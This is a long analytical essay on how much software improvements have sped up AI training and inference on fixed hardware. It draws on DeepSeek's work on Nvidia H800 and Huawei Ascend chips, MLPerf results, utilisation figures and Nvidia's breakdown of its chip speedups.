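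The larger harm to the field may have been weaker competition. Signal65 found cloud prices for the MI355X about 40% below those for the B200. If AMD's chips had been equally easy to use, Nvidia might have had to charge less, and the same budgets would have bought more computing power. The size of that effect is unknown. Some developers also could not switch to Nvidia, especially Chinese developers who had to rely on Huawei's chips because of export controls.

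## DeepSeek on two kinds of chip: co-design on Nvidia and the move to Huawei

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has worked around the limits of both Nvidia and Huawei chips. In 2024 it trained its V3 language model on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. The H800 runs CUDA, Nvidia's mature software platform, so DeepSeek could concentrate on the slower links. In 2025 the company tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, whose software platform is newer, and had to return to Nvidia. By December 2026 it was serving a model to large numbers of users on Ascend chips, but its first full training run on them was reportedly expected in 2027.

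### A fast chip with slow links

The H800's tensor cores are about as fast as the H100's. The two chips differ mainly in NVLink, which connects the eight GPUs in a server. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the H800's NVLink bandwidth as 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. That comes to 200 GB/s in each direction, of which DeepSeek could use about 160. Between servers, each GPU has an InfiniBand link that carries at most 50 GB/s, and about 40 in practice.

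Slow links are a particular problem for V3 because it is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. In most layers, each token uses eight of 256 experts. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so the GPUs have to exchange data at every such layer. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this communication took about as long as the computation. If the two had alternated, the tensor cores would have been idle for at least half the time.

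### Four servers per token

Each of the eight servers holds 32 of a layer's experts. If a token's eight experts are all on different servers, its vector has to cross the InfiniBand network eight times. If several are on the same server, one crossing is enough for all of them, because the GPU that receives the vector can pass it to the server's other GPUs over NVLink. The InfiniBand traffic therefore depends on how many servers hold the token's experts.

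DeepSeek designed V3 so that each token uses experts on at most four servers. Without this limit, a token with randomly chosen experts would visit 5.3 servers on average, so the limit removes about a quarter of the traffic. By the technical report's figures, NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, so each server can pass a token to an average of 3.2 experts before NVLink becomes the slower part. V3 could therefore have used up to 13 experts per token with the same communication time.

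Purely because of the network, the rule forbids some combinations of experts that the model might otherwise have used. Zhao and colleagues tested its effect on accuracy with smaller models but do not give a figure. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the company's next large model, which drops the rule. Its developers redesigned how they divide the work between GPUs and wrote a single kernel that runs the experts' calculations while their data is travelling. This better software probably let them drop the rule, although faster links would have had the same effect if they trained V4 on newer chips.

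### Hiding communication behind computation

DeepSeek also divided V3's layers among 16 groups of GPUs, which work like stations on an assembly line. Batches of text move forward through the groups, and the corrections to the weights move backward. At the start and end of each training step, some groups have no work, and engineers call this idle time a bubble.

DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, feeds batches into both ends of the pipeline at once, so a GPU usually has one batch's forward pass and another's backward pass to work on. It divides each pass into four parts: attention, sending tokens to the experts, the experts' calculations, and collecting the results. It then schedules these parts so that the GPU computes on one batch while the other batch's data is moving over the network.

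The technical report compares the bubble with those of two earlier schedules. $P$ is the number of groups, $F$ the time for a forward pass, $B$ the time for a backward pass, $W$ the part of $B$ spent computing changes to the weights, and $D$ the time for a forward and a backward pass that overlap. The example assumes $P=16$, $F=1$, $B=2$, $W=1$ and $D=3$, so there is no communication to hide.

| Schedule | Idle time | Example |
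|---|---|---|
| 1F1B, the traditional schedule | $(P-1)(F+B)$ | 45 |
| ZB1P, from 2023 | $(P-1)(F+B-2W)$ | 15 |
| DualPipe | $(P/2-1)(D+B-3W)$ | 14 |

In this example DualPipe hardly improves on ZB1P, so its main benefit for V3 must have come from overlapping communication with computation. In the real run, the bubble took 2.06 seconds of each 19.9-second step, or about 10%.

Communication still uses part of the chip even when it overlaps with computation. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processors for sending, forwarding and receiving data, which left the tensor cores in those 20 almost unused. Its engineers wrote the communication kernels partly in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, to keep the transfers from crowding the cache that the computing kernels need. If separate circuits had moved the data, V3 could have trained at most 1.18 times as fast, a gain equal to 1.2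 months of compute growth.

Overlap also cannot fully hide communication that takes longer than the computation it runs alongside, and V3 was already close to that limit. With links half as fast and nothing else changed, each step would have taken roughly twice as long, however good the schedule.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

The H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Programs therefore scale a whole array so that its largest entry just fits the 8-bit range, and a single unusually large entry can make the others less precise.

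Suppose a format can hold only whole numbers up to 100, and an array contains 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1,000. The factor has to be 0.1 to fit the 1,000, so the other entries become 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09, which all round to zero. If the 1,000 were in a different group, the others could use a factor of 100 and become 50, 70 and 90. Real 8-bit formats lose precision more gradually, but they have the same problem. DeepSeek used a separate factor for each group of 128 numbers in a token's vector and for each 128-by-128 block of weights.

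The H800 also adds up products of 8-bit numbers too imprecisely, keeping only about 14 bits of the sum. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernel moves the running sum out of the tensor cores after every 128 products, where it applies the scaling factors and continues adding in 32-bit arithmetic. While one group of threads does this, another keeps the tensor cores busy.

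DeepSeek kept attention, the choice of experts and a few other sensitive steps in 16 or 32 bits. To check the method, it trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each. Their loss, the prediction error that training is meant to reduce, stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

The shorter numbers also halved the data that the GPUs sent to the experts, though the results still came back in 16 bits. Without some reduction in traffic, faster arithmetic would have helped much less, because it shortens the computation that DualPipe uses to hide communication.

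### What the GPU-hours measure

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context window | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, and the total in the technical report excludes all earlier research and experiments. The GPU-hours are consistent with the speed Zhao and colleagues report, 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs. At that speed, pretraining takes 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours.

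DeepSeek put V3's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) at 38.9%, or 43.7% counting attention scores that the model never uses. Both figures overstate how busy the chip was because they are measured against its 16-bit peak, although most of the multiplications ran in 8 bits.

DeepSeek did not publish training speeds for V3 with and without each technique, so only upper limits on its software gains can be estimated. Overlapping communication with computation, when the two take equally long, can at most double the speed, and so can 8-bit arithmetic. Each gain is therefore equivalent to no more than 5.2 months of compute growth. The real figures must be lower, because much of the model's work stayed in formats longer than 8 bits and other developers' schedules already had some overlap.

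DeepSeek published a full-scale comparison of two network layouts. V3 trained equally fast on both, to within about 0.1%. The layout DeepSeek chose can connect up to 16,384 GPUs for an estimated $4,390 each, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network.

Commentators have inferred much larger savings. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares V3's cost of $5–6 million with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the V3 figure covers only the final run at an assumed price, and OpenAI has not published a comparable figure. DeepSeek also had far more hardware than the V3 cluster. TechNode (2025) relayed a report that the company used 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation GPUs for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3.

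Much of V3's real saving in compute came from the model's design. According to Zhao and colleagues, training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, while training the largest Llama 3.1 model, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, takes 2,448 billion. At the same utilisation, a model like Llama's largest would need nearly ten times as many GPU-hours to train on the same text, a difference equal to 17 months of compute growth. The saving also depended on fast communication software, without which the H800s could not have trained such a sparse model efficiently.

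### What DeepSeek asked chip makers to change

DeepSeek's two papers include long lists of requests to hardware companies. Most of the requests are for circuits to replace something DeepSeek had done in software.

| Limit of the H800 | What DeepSeek did | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores add 8-bit products imprecisely | Finished the sums outside the tensor cores | More precise addition in the tensor cores |
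| Tensor cores accept only one scaling factor per array | Applied group factors outside the tensor cores | Tensor cores that accept group factors |
| Converting numbers to 8 bits needs an extra trip to memory | Accepted the delay | Conversion during the transfer |
| Ordinary processors have to move data | Reserved 20 of 132 for this | A separate communication processor |
| NVLink and InfiniBand work differently | Wrote forwarding kernels and limited tokens to four servers | One system for both |

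DeepSeek also wanted priorities for different kinds of data traffic, better detection of silent calculation errors, and memory stacked directly on the chip. Nvidia had already announced support for group scaling factors in its Blackwell chips when the technical report came out, so that workaround was needed only briefly.

DeepSeek designed a number format, LogFMT, that stores logarithms to get more precision out of 8 bits. It performed better than standard 8-bit formats in tests on models with about 7 billion parameters. But DeepSeek did not use it, because GPUs compute logarithms and exponentials slowly and the conversion could have added 50–100% to the communication time.

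Zhao and colleagues also calculate the limit that the network places on V3's text generation speed. If each GPU holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time, sending the data out and back takes 121 microseconds over InfiniBand. This happens twice per layer because two batches take turns, so 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds per token, which allows 67 tokens a second at best. Links of 900 GB/s, like those in Nvidia's GB200 racks, would raise the limit to about 1,200 tokens a second. A faster matrix kernel would not raise the limit, but a change of algorithm made generation 1.8 times as fast by letting V3 guess the token after next and then check the guess.

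### The failed training run of 2025

After R1 came out in January 2025, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips. Olcott and Wu (2025), citing three people familiar with the matter, describe what happened next in a Financial Times article, *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips*. DeepSeek had persistent technical problems training R1's successor, R2, on Ascend, so it used Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which draws on the same reporting, adds that DeepSeek could not complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site.

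Olcott and Wu's sources called these problems the main reason for R2's delay, but other accounts differ. In June, TechNode relayed a report in which The Information blamed a shortage of the H20, another chip Nvidia made for China, and said that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was unhappy with the model's performance. KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025) also mentions slow data labelling. These reasons could all be true, but if the model itself was disappointing, working chips alone would not have got it released on time.

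It is also unclear how much software contributed to the failed run. The Financial Times reported complaints from industry insiders about unstable chips, slow links and inferior software, but these were about Chinese chips in general. Any of these problems could ruin a long training run, because an unstable chip can crash, slow links can make the run too expensive, and a faulty kernel can produce wrong updates to the weights. Nobody has published a diagnosis, so the episode is weak evidence that software in particular was the bottleneck.

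DeepSeek kept preparing its models for Chinese chips. Goldman (2025), in *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, reported that V3.1, released in August 2025, used a number format designed for domestic chips not yet on sale. *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* reports that the company later gave Chinese chip makers early access to V4 but withheld it from Nvidia and AMD, which usually get time to tune their software before a major release.

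### CANN and TileLang

Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN, a set of compilers, kernel libraries and programming tools. Huawei introduced it in 2018 and announced in August 2025, days before the Financial Times article, that it would make CANN open source. Open code lets customers find and fix faults themselves, but somebody still has to write fast kernels for each new model.

CUDA kernels are hard to move to Ascend because they divide the work among threads, while an Ascend chip has separate cores for matrices and vectors, and each instruction applies to many numbers at once. The Ascend 950PR that Shan and Patel tested for SemiAnalysis has 28 matrix cores and 56 vector cores (*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, 2026).

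DeepSeek wrote many of V4's fused kernels in TileLang, which avoids some of this difficulty because its compiler, like Triton's, works out how to run each tile's operations on the chip. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for TileLang and for five of its own kernel libraries, which cover matrix multiplication, attention, communication between experts and other operations. It put the Ascend versions of the matrix and communication libraries in separate repositories, which suggests that it still needed chip-specific code despite the shared language.

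Huawei's manufacturing may add to the work of tuning kernels. Shan and Patel found many variants of the 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, because only a fraction of the chips meet the full specification. A kernel tuned for one variant may not be the best for another.

DeepSeek's model design makes the move easier. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the paper on a smaller model in the V4 family, explains that most layers need only 15 kernels to read a prompt and 11 to generate text. Each kernel combines many operations and is hard to write. Barham and Isard complained in 2019 that reliance on a few large kernels made new ideas hard to try, but it also means that a company moving a finished model to a new chip has fewer kernels to rewrite.

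### Serving on the Ascend 950

In October 2026 DeepSeek released the first version of DeepInfer, the program it uses to serve its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). On 1 December it released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950. That system was already handling substantial traffic from real users, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each reply then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

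These are good speeds for users, but the chips processed only a small part of each request from scratch. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报), reports that 97.2% of the input was already in DeepSeek's cache, leaving an average of about 2,800 new tokens per request. The cache system is a large piece of software, and DeepSeek has not released all of it. The published code also lacks some of the parts that balance traffic between servers and coordinate reading prompts with writing replies, so another company could not expect the same results just by downloading it.

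*DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026), a Chinese news brief, reports DeepSeek's calculation that each chip earned 118 yuan (roughly $17) an hour at off-peak prices. This figure is revenue, so it does not show whether an Ascend chip is cheaper to run than an Nvidia chip. DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but without results for the same traffic on both Ascend and Blackwell, the remaining gap cannot be converted into months of compute growth.

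### Why training is harder

When a company serves a model, the weights stay fixed and the chips run only the forward pass. Engineers can tune a small set of kernels for one model and one chip. If a server crashes, a few users have to wait. Training also needs a backward pass for every operation, and thousands of chips must stay synchronized for weeks. One failed chip can stop all of them, and small numerical errors can build up.

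The best public evidence about training on Ascend comes from post-training, which adjusts a pretrained model and usually needs far less computing than pretraining. In June, James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that the team had used a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to adjust all the parameters of V4-Pro, the largest V4 model. The 910C is older than the 950. A month later, a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute published *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a detailed account of post-training the same model on the same type of chip.

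The Shenzhen team reached an MFU of 11.67% with the available open-source setup. Software changes raised this to 34.22% on the same chips, making the whole training step 2.93 times as fast. That speedup equals eight months of compute growth.

Before the changes, the team found that communication took 52.2% of the total time the chips spent running kernels. Almost half of that went on combining partial results from different chips, and over a third on passing data between groups of layers. Exchanging tokens between experts, V3's main problem on the H800, took only 7.6% of the total because Huawei's system has fast links between its chips.

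Ordinary matrix multiplications already kept the matrix cores more than 90% busy. V4's unusual form of attention, which selects only some of the earlier tokens, ran much less efficiently. It took about a quarter of the computing time, or 12% of the total, and the chip's arithmetic units were idle for most of that time while the chip looked up and moved scattered data. The backward pass, which only training requires, was one of the slowest kernels. Eliminating the attention kernel's running time entirely would have saved no more than about 12% of the total time, so most of the speedup must have come from dividing the work better and reducing the time chips spent waiting.

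An MFU of 34% is not far below V3's 39% on the H800, but the two models and their number formats differ, and MFU does not measure a chip's speed. Software can raise a slow chip's utilisation but not its peak speed. From 34%, perfect software could make the same training run at most 2.9 times as fast, and no real run gets close to full utilisation.

### How long the platform took to build

| Date | Step |
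|---|---|
| 2018 | Huawei introduces CANN |
| By August 2025 | DeepSeek fails to train R2 on Ascend but uses the chips for inference |
| June 2026 | A team reports post-training V4-Pro on 1,000 Ascend chips |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek releases Ascend versions of its kernel libraries |
| December 2026 | DeepSeek releases the code that serves V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950 |
| 2027 (planned) | DeepSeek trains its V5 model on the Ascend 950 |

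Chinese press reports describe the plan for V5, citing unnamed industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, says it would extend the partnership from inference to full training. If the plan succeeds, training on Ascend chips will have become practical for DeepSeek about two years after inference did, and CANN will be nine years old. The delay reflects a change of chip as well as software development, because Huawei replaced the chip in the meantime.

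Shan and Patel already call Huawei's platform mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. The evidence for this is much better for inference than for training. In June 2026, Feng still described Chinese chip makers as struggling with training (*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*).

The wait would probably have been longer without a customer like DeepSeek. Shan and Patel point out that Huawei has no leading AI laboratory of its own to test its chips on demanding models, while DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs. Unlike most of AMD's customers, DeepSeek therefore had a strong reason to write kernels for an unfamiliar chip.

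## How much speed software has added on the same chips

DeepSeek, AMD and the teams working on Huawei's chips each had particular problems to solve, so their gains are weak evidence of how fast software normally improves. MLPerf, a series of speed tests that the industry consortium MLCommons has run since 2018, provides a more regular record. The training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a fixed quality. Nvidia has entered the same chips in successive rounds, so most of the change in speed per chip comes from software.

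As with InferenceX, the manufacturer's engineers tune the entries, so the results show the best software available at each date rather than what an ordinary customer would have had.

### Training on the A100, H100 and Blackwell

Nvidia first entered the A100 in July 2020. Two years later, Nvidia published the gains per chip on the tests that had been in the suite throughout:

| Test | First 16 months | Next 7 months | Total |
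|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (language) | 2.13× | 1.26× | 2.69× |
| DLRM (recommendations) | 1.94× | 1.07× | 2.08× |
| Mask R-CNN (finding objects in images) | 1.78× | 1.13× | 2.01× |
| ResNet-50 (classifying images) | 1.36× | 1.07× | 1.46× |
| MiniGo (playing Go) | 1.13× | 1.04× | 1.17× |
| Geometric mean | 1.63× | 1.11× | 1.81× |

The mean gain over two years equals 4.4 months of compute growth. The yearly gain fell from about 44% in the first period to 20% in the second. Much of the total gain came very early, since Analytics India Magazine's *Explained* reports gains of up to 2.1 times per chip by the June 2021 round.

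The BERT figure is the least certain. *Leading MLPerf Training 2.1 with Full Stack Optimizations for AI*, which Nvidia published five months after the table, reports that the A100's largest gain was 2.5 times, after adjusting for a stricter accuracy target. Nvidia also advertised six times more performance over the same two years, but its largest entries used more chips by the end of that period.

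The H100 improved less. A single H100 server became up to 17% faster in the chip's first six months. On a test based on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 512 H100s then became 27% faster between June 2023 and June 2024. By November 2024 they were 1.3 times as fast as in June 2023, according to IT-Online, so the last five months had added between nothing and 6%. One likely reason for the smaller gains is that the H100 inherited software Nvidia had already improved for the A100, so it started with less waste.

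Blackwell chips have improved faster so far. Between June and November 2025, each GPU became 42% faster at training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. But Nvidia had also begun training in 4-bit numbers and did not report how much of the gain came from that change. The cloud company Lambda cut the time to train a smaller Llama model on one rack of GB300s, the successor to the GB200, from 14.25 to 11.59 minutes between rounds.

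| Chip and training test | Period | Gain | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, mean of five tests | July 2020 to December 2021 | 1.63× | 1.44× |
| A100, mean of five tests | December 2021 to June 2022 | 1.11× | 1.20× |
| H100, GPT-3 | June 2023 to June 2024 | 1.27× | 1.27× |
| H100, GPT-3 | June to November 2024 | 1.00–1.06× | 1.00–1.15× |
| GB200, Llama 3.1 405B, with a change to 4-bit numbers | June to November 2025 | 1.42× | 2.2× |
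| GB300, Llama 3.1 8B | November 2025 to June 2026 | 1.23× | 1.4× |

The yearly rates for the Blackwell chips are extrapolated from short periods soon after launch. If these chips follow the same pattern as the A100 and H100, the rates will fall.

### New code improves most

The same GB300 got faster by very different amounts depending on what it ran. Nvidia compared the chip's speed at serving two models in September 2025 and April 2026. In the "offline" test, all requests are available at once, while in the "server" test they arrive at irregular times and the system must meet response-time limits.

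| Model and test | Gain in about six months | Months of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2.77× | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 1.68× | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 1.52× | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 1.21× | 1.4 |

R1 was new to the suite in September 2025, and its many experts make it harder to spread over GPUs. Llama was older and had a conventional design. Nvidia attributes R1's gains to fewer, faster kernels and a more even division of requests between GPUs. In the next round, in September 2026, software brought up to 1.6 times more speed.

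Training libraries have also become faster on the same chips. Over six months, according to Nvidia, its Megatron Core library became 1.5 times as fast at training DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300, and the version for JAX, Google's framework, became nearly ten times as fast. Megatron Core reached 1,648 trillion operations a second per GPU and JAX reached 1,025, which implies starting speeds of about 1,100 and a little over 100.

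Training V3 with the early JAX version would have been about ten times slower because of the software, a loss equal to 17 months of compute growth. Six months later, choosing JAX made training 1.6 times slower, equal to three and a half months of growth. The tenfold gain mostly reflects how poorly the first version suited this model on this chip, and nobody could repeat it on the finished version.

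### Kernels, shorter numbers and tuning for the test

Nvidia describes many of its changes one by one, with the effect of each on the whole run. They fall into four groups.

| Group | Change | Effect on the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Fusing a matrix multiplication with the function after it, BERT on A100 | 2–4% |
| Kernels | A tile shape that fits the layers better, 3D U-Net on A100 | over 5% |
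| Kernels | Attention that recomputes its softmax, BERT on H100 | 8% |
| Precision | 8-bit matrix multiplications, BERT on H100 | 29% |
| Precision | 8-bit attention, Llama 3.1 8B on Blackwell | 5% |
| Coordination | Fewer waits between the main processor and the GPU, Mask R-CNN on 32 H100s | 25–30% |
| Tuning | Shifting electrical power from the cache to the arithmetic units, GPT-3 on H100 | 4% |
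| Tuning | A batch size that divides the dataset almost evenly, ResNet-50 on A100 | 3.5% |
| Tuning | Faster scoring code, RetinaNet at large scale | 130% |

Speeding up a single kernel usually made the whole run only a few per cent faster, because each kernel accounted for a small part of the running time. The 8-bit attention kernel for Llama was up to 1.3 times as fast as the 16-bit one, but it made the run only 5% faster. By Amdahl's law, this implies that attention had been taking about a fifth of the time.

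Shorter numbers gave more because they speed up the matrix multiplications, but BERT still gained only 29% from a doubled peak.

Nvidia's faster scoring code is the clearest example of a gain that would disappear outside the MLPerf benchmark. MLPerf measures how long a model takes to reach a target score, so the system has to score the model repeatedly during the run. RetinaNet, which finds objects in images, trains in a few minutes on a large cluster, and its scoring ran on CPUs while the GPUs sat idle. Nvidia rewrote the scoring code and made the whole run 2.3 times as fast. In another test, it saved 1.5 seconds by loading a file of image labels faster. Neither change would matter in a training run that lasts two months.

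Other tuning does carry over to other developers' work. Nvidia's BERT entry packed up to three short texts into each 512-token sample, where earlier versions had left empty space or used arrays of varying size. Packing made the run 33% faster on 1,024 GPUs and 10% faster on 4,096. Any developer whose texts vary in length can pack them the same way.

Software raised the training speed of DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300 by 27% in three months, from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations a second per GPU. Nvidia lists enough of the individual gains to compare their sum with this total.

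- Launching the whole training step with one command from the main processor, together with new fused kernels, gave more than 8%.
- Better overlap of communication with computation gave 8%.
- Faster kernels for assigning tokens to experts and moving them gave 5%.
- A more even division of the layers between groups of GPUs gave 4%.

Multiplied together, these gains come to 27%. The match is partly luck, because Nvidia also switched attention to 8-bit numbers without giving a figure for that change, and the gains may overlap. Still, it suggests that no single kernel was responsible. Some of the kernels that assign tokens to experts became five times as fast, but their group added only 5%, so they can have taken no more than about 6% of the running time. On GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, the first item alone made training 93% faster, because that model's kernels finish so quickly that the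 delays between them take up much of the run.

Headlines about MLPerf often mix gains from these causes with gains from new hardware. StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves MLPerf Inference v6.0 Gains* attributes AMD's 4.4-fold and 4.8-fold gains over earlier rounds mainly to 4-bit numbers. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* warns against comparing Nvidia's 2.7-fold gain, which came from software, with AMD's 3.1-fold gain, which came with a new chip. Nvidia describes the rise from 606 trillion operations a second on the GB200 to 1,648 trillion on the GB300 as roughly threefold "in a single generation". But in MLPerf's training tests, where both chips ran recent software, the GB300 was at most 1.6 times as fast, according to Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. If that ratio holds for V3, software accounts for the rest of the rise, a factor of at least 1.7.

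### Utilisation in large training runs

Published figures for model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of their chips' peak speed that large training runs use, rose between 2020 and 2022 and have shown no clear upward trend since. One might expect MFU to keep rising if software keeps improving.

An estimate for Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, shows how the calculation works. The model has about 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training needed

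$$6 \times 70\times10^{9} \times 15\times10^{12} = 6.3\times10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

Meta used 6.4 million H100 GPU-hours, or 23 billion GPU-seconds, so each GPU averaged 273 trillion useful operations a second. That is 28% of the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion, a ratio called model FLOPs utilization (MFU). Counting the arithmetic for attention raises the MFU to about 30%.

This is lower than the 38–43% Meta published for its larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. One likely reason is that GPU-hours include lost time, which published MFU figures usually leave out.

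| Model | Year | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Nvidia V100 | 21% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 Google TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,192 to 16,384 Nvidia H100 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 Nvidia H800 | 39% |
| Deep Ignorance | 2025 | Nvidia H100 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, post-training by the Shenzhen team | 2026 | Huawei Ascend 910C | 34% |
| Reflection's Beam | 2026 | 6,144 GPUs | 21% |

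The first two figures come from Google's paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. That paper introduced MFU and estimated it for GPT-3, for which OpenAI had not published a value. The highest figure belongs to a model with about 7 billion parameters, which is far easier to spread over GPUs than the others. Around 50% is typical of large-scale training, according to He, though none of the very large runs in the table reached that level. Ordinary software uses far less of a processor's peak, which He puts at well under 1% most of the time.

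MFU can stay flat while software improves because chips' peak speed keeps rising. Suppose a chip spends 60 seconds of a 100-second training step doing arithmetic at its peak speed and 40 seconds waiting for data, so its MFU is 60%. A new chip does arithmetic twice as fast but waits just as long, so the step takes 70 seconds and MFU falls to 43%. Engineers then overlap half of the waiting with the arithmetic, cutting the step to 50 seconds. The software has made training 1.4 times as fast on the same chip, and MFU is back at 60%.

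In the Mask R-CNN test, removing waits between the CPU and the GPU made the H100 25–30% faster but did little for the A100, which was slow enough that the CPU could usually keep up. Bigger clusters add to the waiting, and Meta's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) fell from 43% to 41% when it doubled the number of GPUs to 16,384.

A change of number format has a similar effect. In the GPT-3 test, each H100 reached 904 trillion operations a second. That is 91% of the chip's 16-bit peak but only 46% of its 8-bit peak, and the entry used 8-bit numbers for much of the work. The GB200 reached up to 1,960 trillion on Llama 3.1 405B in 2025, and the GB300 reached 1,648 trillion on DeepSeek-V3 in 2026. These results are 39% and 33% of the chips' 8-bit peak, which is about 5,000 trillion for both. Speed per GPU roughly doubled after 2024 while utilisation fell, although part of the fall comes from DeepSeek-V3's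 experts, which need more communication.

When Nvidia moved Llama 3.1 405B to 4-bit numbers, each GPU became 42% faster. The peak speed for the new format was twice as high, so utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, fell by 29%.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain in ten years

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken down the roughly thousandfold rise in peak single-chip inference speed over a decade. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) covers the rise from the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations a second, to the H100, at 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, at 20,000 trillion.

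| Source of the gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Larger chip | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Shorter numbers help because the circuits that multiply them are smaller, so a designer can fit many more on a chip. In Dally's figures, a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes up 7,700 square micrometres, while one for 8-bit integers takes up 282.

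Complex instructions use a smaller share of their energy on overhead. The chip uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its inputs. The arithmetic in a 16-bit multiply-and-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. A tensor-core instruction, which multiplies small matrices, uses 110 picojoules on arithmetic and has the same 30 picojoules of overhead.

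Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips since the A100 can double their peak speed if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This is the most doubtful item in the list, because most models' weights aren't arranged like that, and developers have to prune them first and check that the models are still accurate. Even then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hopper H200 breaks MLPerf benchmark record with TensorRT*, sparsity made Llama 2 only 33% faster at inference. Without sparsity, the gain to the H100 is 500-fold.

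The division between the other items is also inexact. The Next Platform, covering the same talk, attributes 4× to number formats and 100× to the chip's architecture, including its instructions. Going from 32 to 8 bits cuts the data to a quarter but shrinks the multiplication circuit by much more, and the two accounts probably count these two savings differently.

### Why hardware and software gains have no clean split

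All the figures in Dally's breakdown are peak rates, and a program from 2012 would have got very little of the increase. Better manufacturing speeds up existing code without any changes. The other three items multiply to 400 of the thousandfold gain, and each depends on new software:

- A program has to request tensor-core instructions explicitly and arrange its data in the layout they need.
- Short number formats need scaling factors and a choice of which steps to keep at higher precision, as in DeepSeek's 8-bit training.
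- Sparsity needs pruned weights and kernels that can read them in compressed form.

Much of the software gain depends equally on the hardware. The 29% that BERT gained from 8-bit floating-point multiplication counts as a software gain if the chip stays fixed, because a new library made the same H100 run faster. It also counts as a hardware gain over the A100, which doesn't support that arithmetic. Adding a "hardware share" to a "software share" would therefore count it twice.

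MLPerf results can show the order in which the gains arrived. By November 2022, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been at its debut. New software had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast, and the H100 was up to 2.6 times as fast as the improved A100. Over those two and a half years, better software for the A100 increased speed about as much as moving from the improved A100 to the H100 and the software written for it.

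### Proebsting's law

The best-known estimate of what compilers contribute to the speed of ordinary programs is much lower. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting observed that compiler improvements double the speed of typical programs every 18 years (Scott, 2001, *On Proebsting's Law*). That is 3.9% a year, and training compute grows by that much in nine days.

Proebsting reasoned that the ratio of a program's speed when compiled with optimisation to its speed when compiled without it measures everything compiler optimisation has contributed to that program. He assumed a ratio of about 4 after about 36 years of research, which is two doublings. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a later blog post with the same title, quotes him as concluding that researchers might do better to work on programmers' productivity.

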